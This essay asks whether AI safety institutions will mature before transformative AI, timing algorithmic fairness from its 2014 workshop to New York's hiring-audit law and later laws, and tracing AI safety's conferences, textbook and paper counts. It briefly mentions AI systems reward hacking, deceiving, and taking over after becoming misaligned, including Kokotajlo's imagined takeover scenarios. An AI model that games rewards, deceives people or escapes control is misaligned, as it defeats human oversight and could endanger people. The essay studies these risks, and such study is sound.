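# Will AI Safety Institutions Mature Before Transformative AI?

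## The argument and what counts as arriving in time

AI safety is a field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), it began with philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated very capable AI as a threat to human survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned that worry into a technical agenda of five problems, including reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. Effective altruism, a movement that ranks causes by how much good a person can do in them, has heavily influenced the field since.

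Organisations and rules have grown up around the research. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety frameworks, policies that set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. Several governments run AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks (Britain now calls its own the AI Security Institute). People whom the developers do not control also carry out some independent evaluation, testing a model or a claim about its safety. Most of these arrangements are only a few years old, and it is unclear whether they will mature before AI changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

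One way to guess is to look at a neighbouring field. Algorithmic fairness studies discrimination and accountability in automated decisions, for instance when software scores job applicants. It took about nine years to get from its first dedicated workshop to a textbook and an enforced law. Set against the shorter AI forecasts, that record suggests the following argument:

1. Algorithmic fairness, a field comparable to AI safety, took about a decade to mature.
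2. AI safety will mature at a similar pace.
3. Transformative AI may arrive before AI safety has matured.
4. Institutions that mature after transformative AI arrives, or only just before, can do little to affect it.
5. So mature AI safety institutions may come too late.

The argument concludes only that safety institutions may mature too late. Someone could accept every line whether they put the chance of transformative AI coming first at 20% or 80%, though their response would presumably be very different in each case. The argument also needs a date from which to measure the pace, because a field already halfway through a ten-year process has only five years left. The premise about late institutions tends to go unstated, although the claim that they would be "too late" depends on it.

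The argument is a reconstruction. It seems to have no single published source, and its parts come from people who were mostly writing about something else. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) supplies the comparison, since it treats AI safety and fair machine learning as young technical subfields with substantial overlaps and little contact. Each grew from a social risk, extinction for safety and inequity for fairness. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) focuses more on the differences. Safety researchers forecast capabilities from the opinions of experts, who are largely technical people, while fairness researchers look to people with little power, who often encounter a harmful technology first. Both works compare what the fields study and whom they listen to, but not how fast they build institutions, so "comparable" in the first premise rests only on a general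 resemblance between the fields.

The urgency comes instead from Vykhrest (2025), who claims in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that there is no time to repeat the slow learning curve of internet and social media governance. She has worked in trust and safety, the field that protects users of online platforms, and says it spent two decades learning to handle problems much like those AI now raises. For example, technology companies had no formal way to share intelligence about terrorist content until they set up a joint forum, and by then Islamic State material had been circulating for years. She argues that AI leaves less room for such delays because people are adopting it so quickly, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months.

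That figure measures how quickly people adopt a product, not how soon AI will transform society, and many of her examples are harms that chatbots and other current systems already cause. Her case therefore supports urgency but doesn't say when transformative AI will arrive. She also thinks AI safety can use the older field's lessons to do in much less time what took that field decades, so she disagrees with the premise that it must develop at the same pace.

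### What each stage supplies

Institutionalization is how a research concern gains lasting venues, training, textbooks, funding, standards and law that do not depend on a few people. Each stage supplies something a field needs, and a field that goes without one has to get what it supplies some other way.

Workshops give a field a shared problem. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book on scientific revolutions, Kuhn describes the study of light before Newton as split among many competing schools. No writer could take a common body of belief for granted, so each one "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations". A workshop doesn't fix this by itself, but it brings scattered people into one room, where they can at least find out whether they are worried about the same thing.

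Conferences supply results that somebody other than the author has checked, so the next researcher can build on them. Kuhn's history of electricity illustrates how this helps a field. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Once Benjamin Franklin's theory had won most of them over, they stopped arguing about fundamentals, chose which phenomena to pursue, and designed special equipment to study them.

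With courses and textbooks, the field can train newcomers and grow without its founders teaching each one in person. Students who learn from the same worked examples will also seldom disagree about the basics later.

Standards and law supply enforcement. Until they exist, a company that finds a safeguard too expensive can drop it.

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that enforcement depends on earlier research. In its thought experiment, the world has halted AI progress and officials must decide who may proceed. If several teams understood present systems well enough to write parts of them by hand and to predict their odd failures, officials could follow the scientists' consensus and license the most promising approach. That would be difficult, but perhaps survivable. In the alternative case, one company points out how rarely its model uses bad language,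 another reports that its tests show no ability to deceive yet, and a third proposes to have AI systems supervise each other. Without a mature science to consult, an official could not tell which of these, if any, was a real solution. This is one essayist's prediction, not a finding about how regulators have behaved, but it explains why someone who wants a law might also care about how mature the science is.

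The stages need not come in this order, or come at all. Kuhn observed that journals, societies and a place in the curriculum have usually accompanied a science's first agreed framework, but he exempted medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet an outside social need. AI safety looks closer to medicine than to optics in this respect. Kuhn added that the trappings of a specialty had recently become prestigious in themselves, so a field may well acquire a journal before it has an agreed framework. Reaching the early stages doesn't guarantee the later ones. *On Institutionalization of Sociology of Education* reports that sociologists of education in Russia share a subject and its key concepts but lack a coordinated community and the university programmes to train successors, and that the field has stagnated.

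### Existing and working

An institution, or set of institutions, is mature when it can train people, check claims independently, set and enforce standards, and survive a change of leaders or funders.

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, draw the same distinction for government agencies in developing countries. They separate an institution's form, what it looks like, from its function, what it does, and they blame decades of failed development policy on confusing the two. In one of their cases, rural schooling in India, the schools and teaching posts existed, but a research team that began surveying selected states in 1996 found 48 percent of teachers absent in the rural areas.

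Two terms from Pritchett and colleagues are useful for AI. *Isomorphic mimicry* means copying the outward form of an organisation that succeeds elsewhere, in a way that hides a lack of function. It persists because funders and other outsiders reward the form. An AI safety institute with a director, a budget and a website, but no way to examine a model before its release, would be an example. *Premature load bearing* means giving a young organisation tasks that are too complex, too soon and too often. Pritchett and colleagues argue that these demands undercut local learning and political support for the reform. Short timelines seem likely to make this worse, since anyone who expects transformative AI in a few years will want a new institute to take on the hardest questions immediately.

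The parallel is loose, because the evidence concerns weak states, and a rich government can hire specialists in a way that a struggling school system cannot. But the distinction between the date an institution is founded and the date it first does its job still applies. The argument depends on the second date, which is much harder to look up.

### Which date is the deadline

Transformative AI, the other half of the comparison, is hard to define. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, uses the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In the foundation's experience, most people misunderstand this definition, partly because it sounds like talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares several definitions and finds that the term is vague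 in a more basic way. One proposed example is AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs, but it is far from obvious what it would take for such an advance to cause change on that scale.

METR, which tests frontier models, notes that the term "transformative AI" emphasises change in society, while some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) use an economic threshold such as $100 billion in profits. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord offers some rough markers of transformative AI: it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if it pursued aims its makers did not intend), it has left half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to be seriously disrupted, so for many purposes people want their plans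 to succeed before it. Forecasters often ask about something narrower, such as when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their dates don't necessarily apply to any of Ord's markers.

People with short timelines now think transformative AI is likely within about five years. Ord, drawing on an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT "short" meant roughly 10 to 20 years, and "long" meant no sign of AGI for the next 30. Now many firm believers in long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. So a field that needs a decade to mature could have started from nothing and finished within the old short timeline, but not within the new one.

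Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. An institution that isn't ready when a fast takeoff begins will probably never get to act, but in a slow takeoff there may be years to finish building it.

Even an institution that works needs some time to have an effect. Its lead time is the number of years it must be working before transformative AI arrives if it is to influence how developers build that AI and how people use it. Write M for the year the institution starts working, L for its lead time and T for the year transformative AI arrives. The institution is in time if

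M + L ≤ T.

An institution that starts working in 2031 with a lead time of three years is in time for an arrival in 2034, and misses an arrival in 2033 despite having come first. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

Building time is easily confused with lead time. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, but most of that goes on planning, finding a publisher, writing and printing. Lead time in the sense above covers only the last part, the year or more it takes the finished book to reach its readers. A training programme's lead time, counted from when it opens, can be much longer. *Is the time crunch for AI safety movement building now* lists the steps: organisers plan a programme, run it, improve it and scale it up, several cohorts pass through, and then the graduates still have to advance in their careers.

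Lead time can also be long because the chance to change the outcome closes early. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date to plan around is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. It might fall years before any famous milestone. In one of his examples, a developer still has a superhuman system contained, but nobody knows how to align it, competitors are about to build their own, and too little time remains to persuade them of the danger. In another, takeoff is slow, but so many people profit from weaker systems as they spread through the economy that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. These cases are imagined, but they show that a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee extra time. Kokotajlo also allows that influence might fade over several years instead of ending on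 one day.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, however, separates the invention of new AI methods from the making of products, people's and firms' decisions to use them, and their spread through society, which can require changes to firms, norms and laws. A model might therefore be capable of transforming the economy years before it does so. *My AI Opinions* roughly estimates the delay between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, giving a 25% chance that it is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. These are one writer's guesses, but if they are anywhere near right, bodies that govern the use of AI, such as a medical regulator, could have years after the capability appears. The delay would not help bodies that govern how developers train AI.

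Institutions face different deadlines, depending on the decisions they exist to improve. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney quotes the legal researchers Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, who argue similarly that because predictions about transformative AI are uncertain, governments should make sure they have the capacity to decide well whenever important decisions come up.

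### Where the argument can fail

The nine years come from one field, fairness, and AI safety may mature faster or slower.

Safety may also be able to skip stages. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, leaving behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths. If governments and frontier developers take ideas directly from that ecosystem, the time that fairness spent in its academic stages may be a poor guide to how long safety needs.

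Immature institutions may be good enough. An institute that cannot yet train a profession or enforce a standard might still catch one dangerous model before release. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, Casper treats safety as an ongoing struggle rather than a technical problem to be solved once. If he is right, no institution is ever finished, so it makes more sense to compare a half-built one with none than with a finished one.

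## How long algorithmic fairness took from first workshop to enforced law

The first workshop dedicated to algorithmic fairness took place in Montreal on 12 December 2014, at NIPS (later renamed NeurIPS), a large annual conference on machine learning. The abstract for the workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cited a White House report from that year, which warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it. The organisers asked computer scientists how to define fairness formally, and how to remove bias from a classifier, a program that sorts people or things into categories, while keeping it accurate.

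One of the panellists described the day in a blog post four days later, mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). Michael Tschantz reported an experiment with fake Google users who differed only in gender, in which the "men" saw far more adverts about getting jobs that paid over $200,000. Sorelle Friedler discussed how to make a résumé-sorting model fair when removing race from the data isn't enough, because a postcode can stand in for it. The panellist knew of nobody else working on such questions when leaving a job to study them in 2011, but at the workshop there was a room full of lawyers, computer scientists and policy people to argue with.

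The field got its own conference on 23 and 24 February 2018, 3.2 years after the workshop. The organisers of ACM FAccT, then called FAT*, expected over 450 people at New York University's law school. A committee of 46 researchers chose a programme that included 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials. The press release gave the workshop's age as "over four years", which doesn't fit a start in December 2014. The organisers may have been counting yearly editions, as there would have been four from 2014 to 2017. If the workshop really was that old, every interval measured from it would be about a year longer, but the panellist wrote in 2014 as if nothing like it had happened before.

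Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised the 2014 workshop. Barocas then chaired the 2018 conference, and both went on to write the textbook, so for several years much depended on a few people. In 2019 the conference affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a long-established professional society. Jamie Morgenstern and danah boyd chaired it that year, and ACM FAccT lists chairs for eight tracks, from privacy theory to law and policy. 2019 is therefore a better date than 2018 for when fairness had a venue that could outlast its founders.

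In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) collected 224 papers from the conference's first four years and found that machine learning and quantitative work on fairness had crowded out discussion of wider policy and governance. The authors, reviewers and organisers they surveyed generally thought the conference had affected the outside world less than expected. Only 60 of the 918 people they emailed replied, so the survey is weak evidence of what the community thought, though insiders had little reason to be harsh.

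The textbook grew out of courses that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan taught separately at Cornell, Berkeley and Princeton in autumn 2017, according to their *About the book*. MIT Press published it in 2023, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Algorithmic Fairness* calls it the first dedicated textbook on the subject. If it was published in December 2023, it appeared 9.0 years after the workshop. The true figure may be a month or so lower, because the book's website, *Fairness and machine learning*, gives only the year, but its last update, on 10 November, already announces the book as published.

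Students could take a course on fairness less than three years after the workshop, before the hardcover came out, and the same authors gave tutorials at two conferences that winter. The nine years from workshop to hardcover therefore overstate how long the field took to start training newcomers. They better reflect how long it took before a teacher who had never met the founders could order a finished book and teach from it.

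### New York's hiring law

The City of New York began enforcing *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) a few months before the textbook came out. The law covers automated employment decision tools, software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for race and gender bias, post the results on its website, and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

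Council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored the bill in early 2020, and the city enacted it in late 2021, about seven years after the workshop. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then had to write the detailed rules. CIO Dive reports that the department proposed a first version in September 2022, held a hearing in November, revised the text in December, held another hearing in January, and changed the text again. It also postponed the start of enforcement twice. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, 8.6 years after the workshop. Passing the bill and writing the rules took about three and a half of those years, and faster research would probably not have shortened that time.

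The audits calculate an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. The city borrowed the ratio from employment law, so Local Law 144 may owe less to fairness research than its place at the end of the chronology suggests. The city left out the 0.8 threshold, so an employer can use a tool with a ratio of 0.5 without breaking this law, as long as it publishes the ratio.

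*Null Compliance* is the best early evidence on whether employers obeyed the law. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students, acting as job seekers, looked for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found the search slow and frustrating, and often clicked through well over a dozen pages without finding anything. After checking the results and emailing the employers, the researchers had audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Only 11 employers had published both.

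These figures can't establish mass disobedience, though they suggest it. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether its use is covered. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, have decided that its tool is exempt, still be looking for an auditor, or be withholding a bad result. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, so the researchers call a missing audit "null compliance" rather than non-compliance. Of the 26 employers that answered the follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

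The sample is limited mostly to employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students never submitted applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. They also searched four months after enforcement began, when auditing hiring software was still a new trade.

The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, nine fell below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Employers also left out a fifth of the ratios because the group made up less than 2% of the data, which the rules allow, and most of these gaps concerned indigenous people. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding a bad audit would be rational, because a bad ratio on a company's own website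 could become evidence in a federal discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fines. The researchers' figures are what one would expect if employers were hiding bad audits on a large scale, though the researchers can't prove that they are.

Two years later the city had not done much better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that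 all 32 had already published audits, so the department was checking companies that had at least tried to comply. Its review did not cover the much larger group that had published nothing.

The department mostly waits for complaints, and very few arrive. When the Comptroller's auditors tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The helpline told one tester to take the complaint to the employer it was about. *Null Compliance* says the department has no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the auditors concluded that it has the power and rarely uses it. The department blamed limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted ten of the auditors' thirteen recommendations, including better complaint handling and more help from the city's technology office. It refused to set up a process for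 finding violations without a complaint, or to research why complaints are so rare.

Pritchett and colleagues' distinction between form and function fits this case well. Fairness had an enforced law, in form, after 8.6 years, but at the end of the audit period, 10.5 years after the workshop, the department still could not reliably tell who was breaking it. The law may have done some good anyway. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs, and others presumably had to find out for the first time what their software did. But nobody yet knows whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring.

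Much of this looks fixable. The researchers suggest covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it. They also suggest publishing all the audits in one place and setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. A second city could copy those changes and avoid some of New York's mistakes, so it might take less time to get a working law.

### Colorado and Europe

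New York's law is a city ordinance about one kind of software, and broader laws have taken longer. Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024 (Mondaq, *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules*, 2026), 9.4 years after the workshop. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive state AI statute in the United States. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a much broader duty than publishing a number.

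Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. Lawmakers had been trying to revise it since the governor signed it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the law's start date, he signed a replacement. The new act repeals and reenacts the old provisions with new requirements, according to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It drops the duty of care against discrimination, the yearly impact assessments and the duty to report problems to the Attorney General. From 1 January 2027, companies must instead tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them, such as a job or a loan. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and, on request, must offer a human review where that is commercially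 reasonable.

Enforcement may start later than that because the AI company xAI has challenged the act in federal court. Colorado adopted final rules in November 2026. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI then had 28 days to ask the court to block the act. A court order bars the Attorney General from enforcing it until 14 days after a ruling on that request. So for two years Colorado had a law requiring companies to try to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but no company ever had to comply with it.

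The European Union has also postponed its requirements for companies. The part of its AI Act closest to fairness covers "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software; general-purpose models have separate rules. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those dates are 13.0 and 13.6 years after the workshop, and companies only have to begin complying then. If European regulators take as long as New York's to learn the job, the requirements will have little practical effect for several more years.

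Fairness therefore looks fastest if the count stops at the first law to take effect anywhere. For law that covers a whole continent, or that forbids the harm instead of requiring disclosure, a better figure is closer to 13 years than to nine.

### Counting from the first papers

The workshop is a convenient starting date, but research on algorithmic fairness began earlier. The Max Planck Institute, where Hardt now works, dates the pioneering research to the early 2010s. Counting from the start of 2011, the year the blogger quit to study these questions, adds almost four years to every interval.

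| Milestone | Date | Years since the workshop | Years since the start of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses that led to the textbook | Autumn 2017 | about 2.7 | about 6.7 |
| First stand-alone conference | February 2018 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Conference affiliates with the ACM | 2019 | 4 to 5 | 8 to 9 |
| New York begins enforcing Local Law 144 | July 2023 | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| Textbook | Late 2023 | about 9.0 | about 12.9 |
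| Colorado's replacement law applies | January 2027 | 12.1 | 16.0 |
| EU high-risk duties, first group | December 2027 | 13.0 | 16.9 |
| EU high-risk duties, second group | August 2028 | 13.6 | 17.6 |

It is reasonable to start counting from either the first papers or the first workshop, as long as we use the same starting point for both fields. AI safety also had papers before it had workshops. Measuring fairness from its first workshop and safety from its first papers would make safety look slower than it is, and doing the reverse would make it look faster.

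Starting the count in 2011 also changes which part of the process looks slow. Fairness researchers got a conference of their own about seven years after the early papers, but only three years after the first workshop. A law was in force between five and six years after the conference. Academia therefore looks slower than politics when measured from the papers, and faster when measured from the workshop, so a claim about which one is the slow part can depend entirely on which row and column one reads.

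### Ten technology fields

Algorithmic fairness is only one field. Snodin and Megan Kinniment looked at ten academic fields that each aim to develop a technology, including fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines and AI. They wanted to know when each field became self-sustaining, meaning that it could attract money and expertise "without reliance on a particular small group of people or funding sources". Such a field is likely to receive steady funding from various sources, has many groups seeking that funding, and has researchers who agree on the main problems.

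In 1993, for example, some theorists were working on quantum computing, apparently with money meant for basic science, but Snodin thinks this was too little to keep a field going. Shor's algorithm, a theoretical result with obvious implications for national security, followed in 1994. By 1996 parts of the US government were organising workshops and calling for research proposals, and Snodin counts the field as self-sustaining from then.

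Each field's years are counted from when somebody first deliberately explored the technology. Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years. The individual times were 5 (genetic circuits), 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years (clean meat, which is grown from cells instead of taken from animals). Atomically precise manufacturing, which aims to build things atom by atom, and a programme of research into reversing ageing were not yet self-sustaining when Snodin was writing, one after 31 years and the other after 40.

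The median of 18 years excludes the two unfinished fields, so it understates how long fields took. With all ten included, the median is between 19 and 26 years. Snodin also used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method common in medical studies, which counts an unfinished field as having taken at least as long as it has so far. This gave a mean of 31 years.

Snodin advises readers to start by treating the results as facts about these ten fields and no others. He and Kinniment preferred relatively large fields, partly because data was easier to find. That probably pushes the times up, since large fields may take longer to establish themselves. They also struggled to find fields that had made some progress and then faded, which probably pushes the times down, so it's hard to say whether 18 years is too long or too short. They knew the two unestablished fields through effective altruist, rationalist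 and futurist circles, which may favour unusually ambitious technologies. They usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, mostly with Wikipedia and web searches, and the year in which it became self-sustaining was often a matter of judgement.

Before becoming self-sustaining, all eight established fields in the dataset received at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders who accepted a high risk of failure. Some took more than ten years to become established after that funding began. The two unestablished fields had received such funding for a decade or more, but both lacked an early prototype and faced opposition from mainstream scientists. These two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a few million dollars a year is not enough to make a field self-sustaining.

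Fairness took nine years, half the median of 18, but the two figures cover different periods in a field's development. Snodin counts until a field can survive without its founders, which may happen long before anyone writes a textbook or passes a law. He also starts counting earlier. His short history of how AI became established ends with a workshop at Dartmouth, where many of the researchers first met, whereas the count for fairness starts with a workshop.

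A more comparable period would run from the early 2010s to about 2019, when the fairness conference had new chairs, the backing of a professional society, and funding from foundations as well as companies. That is about eight years, shorter than for every field on Snodin's list except genetic circuits. The 2019 endpoint is a judgement call, much like Snodin's. Fairness researchers also didn't have to develop physical technology such as reactors or cultured meat, which may explain part of the difference.

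## How far AI safety has gone through the academic stages

AI safety seems to have held its first workshops at about the same time as fairness, but it took much longer to get a conference. In 2021, when the fairness conference was in its fourth year, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* noted that safety still had none of its own. Safety researchers met at workshops and panels inside the big machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. Those workshops appear to go back to the mid-2010s, but the starting date is approximate because safety has no obvious counterpart to the Montreal meeting of December 2014.

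Two meetings could claim to be the first stand-alone conference. AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research ran Technical AI Safety 2024 in April 2024. They hoped it would become the event where people in technical safety expect to find each other, according to the organisers' account, *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well*. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) now looks like the stronger candidate, because it meets every year and publishes proceedings. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, hosted IASEAI's first conference at its Paris headquarters on 6 and 7 February 2025. Attendance was by invitation only, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*.

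The second conference was also held in Paris, from 24 to 26 February 2026, according to the German research centre DFKI's *IASEAI2026 conference interdisciplinary collaboration for safe and trustworthy AI*. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* puts attendance at more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, though the article reads more like promotion than reporting. AAAI Press, an established academic publisher, handled the accepted papers. Papers from the second conference came out in July 2026. The IASEAI proceedings list 58 items.

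Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025) is the clearest candidate for a first textbook. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit he directs, announced the book in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Anyone could read it online by the end of May 2024, and the Center planned an online course based on it for that July to October. The print edition followed around the end of the year. Hendrycks gives the publication date as 2024 on the book's website, while a library record gives 2025 but shows that the library had the book by 5 December 2024.

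For years safety researchers used an online forum where other fields would have used a journal. The *AI Alignment Forum* opened officially on 29 October 2018, replacing a smaller forum from around 2015. Its founders thought a website could review work faster and more widely than a conference or journal. A group of researchers has since decided that the field needs a journal. *An alignment journal coming soon* proposes paying reviewers, crediting them by name, and having them write a summary of each paper they assess. A later announcement, *The alignment journal organization personnel and scope*, names eight senior editors and gives October as the planned date for opening submissions to everyone.

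| Academic milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| First dedicated workshops | Mid-2010s (approximate) |
| First stand-alone conference | April 2024 (Tokyo) or February 2025 (IASEAI) |
| Textbook, online | By the end of May 2024 |
| Online course based on the textbook | July to October 2024 |
| Textbook, in print | Around December 2024 |
| IASEAI conference proceedings | July 2026 |
| Dedicated journal | Editors named, open submissions planned |
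| University courses and doctoral places | No single starting date |

University courses and doctoral places are hard to date because departments create them one at a time, and there seems to be no reliable count. The date of the online course is a poor substitute, since a nonprofit ran the course and it led to no degree.

Fairness research had its own conference almost six years before it had a textbook, whereas safety research got both within about a year, so a textbook can arrive before a field has had much time to argue in public about what belongs in it. According to Transformer, Hendrycks, who wrote the safety textbook, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, "misguided". Interpretability in the broad sense is also the largest topic in published safety research. In an established science, it would be odd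 for the main textbook's author to have such doubts about one of the most popular lines of work.

### Papers at the major conferences

The best measure of the field's recent growth is a November 2026 count of safety papers at ten major conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found 34 in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. About 85% of the safety papers from 2020 to 2025 appeared in 2024 and 2025. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook the share on AI ethics, which had stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

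Silva collected 69,290 titles and abstracts from seven conferences on machine learning and language processing and three on ethics. A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. This left 3,172 possible safety papers, including doubtful cases. A second model reviewed those and dropped any in which safety was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182.

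Deciding what counts as a side note was the least reliable step. A model from a different company repeated this step on a sample of safety and ethics papers and agreed with the original model 85% of the time, but most papers pass this test, so the two would often have agreed by chance. One of the researchers then read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the original model on 29. Errors of this size would change the yearly totals somewhat, but could hardly produce a rise in the yearly total from 34 to 1,282.

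The definition of safety matters more. Silva counts work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, a definition drawn from companies' safety frameworks and recent research agendas. *Mind the Gap!*, the earlier study of the split between safety and ethics, used a much broader definition. Silva's collection includes 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* classified as safety, but Silva's method classified only 27% of them that way. It classified most of the others as reliability or general machine learning.

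The narrow definition probably exaggerates the growth. It counts a paper on fooling an image classifier as reliability research but a paper on fooling a chatbot as safety research. Some researchers who moved from image classifiers to chatbots were therefore newly counted as safety researchers, though their methods hadn't changed much.

The count also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. Much safety research appears only there, so the omission matters more than it would in most fields. The figures are therefore a reasonable guide to how much safety research has passed academic review, but not to how much exists.

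### The mid-2010s or the years after 2022

Several pieces of evidence support a start in the mid-2010s. The first workshops, the forum's predecessor and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley all date from around then. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) searched publication databases and found a significant increase in research from 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found growth from 2016.

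Both of those studies, however, define safety broadly. Juric and colleagues include fairness, privacy and explainability, and explainability accounted for more of the growth than any other topic. Topics closer to concerns about uncontrollable AI, such as reward hacking and whether people can interrupt a running system, were still small. Among the papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed, the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. So the papers that multiplied after 2015 were mostly about making ordinary machine learning dependable, and many of the people who wrote them may never have considered themselves part of a field concerned with extinction.

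The case for a later start is that the field was too small to build much before 2023. Silva counts 34 papers from 2020, few enough for one person to read in a month. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed people who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Silva's count rises most sharply between 2023 and 2024, and the conference and the textbook appeared at about the same time. On this view, the workshops of the 2010s were a false start, and it would be unfair to count years when almost nobody was available to build anything.

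The choice of start date makes a large difference. Counting from the middle of 2015, safety took almost ten years to reach its first IASEAI conference, compared with just over three for fairness. It took about as long as fairness did to reach a printed textbook. Counting from the start of 2023, safety reached both in about two years.

The earlier date seems better for comparing AI safety with the field of fairness, which we date from its first workshop, when it was tiny too. The burst of activity after 2022 also built on earlier work. The textbook could draw on a decade of existing ideas, and many of the conference organisers had been in the field for years. But the later date is useful for judging speed, because it suggests that once a field has ideas and a few experienced people, money and attention can get it a conference and a textbook very quickly.

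### Evidence and supervisors

Safety researchers mostly study models by running tests on them. Of the safety papers Silva counted, 94% rely on automated measurements. About 1% draw on data from human participants, 0.8% on deployed systems and 0.4% on audits. Ethics papers use participants about nine times as often, deployed systems about six times as often and audits about twelve times as often.

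Some of this is unavoidable, since researchers can't collect evidence from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The lack of research on audits is harder to excuse. Only 13 of the 2,182 safety papers are mainly about auditing or third-party evaluation, even though companies already sell models that outsiders could examine, and checking developers' claims will require people who know how to do it.

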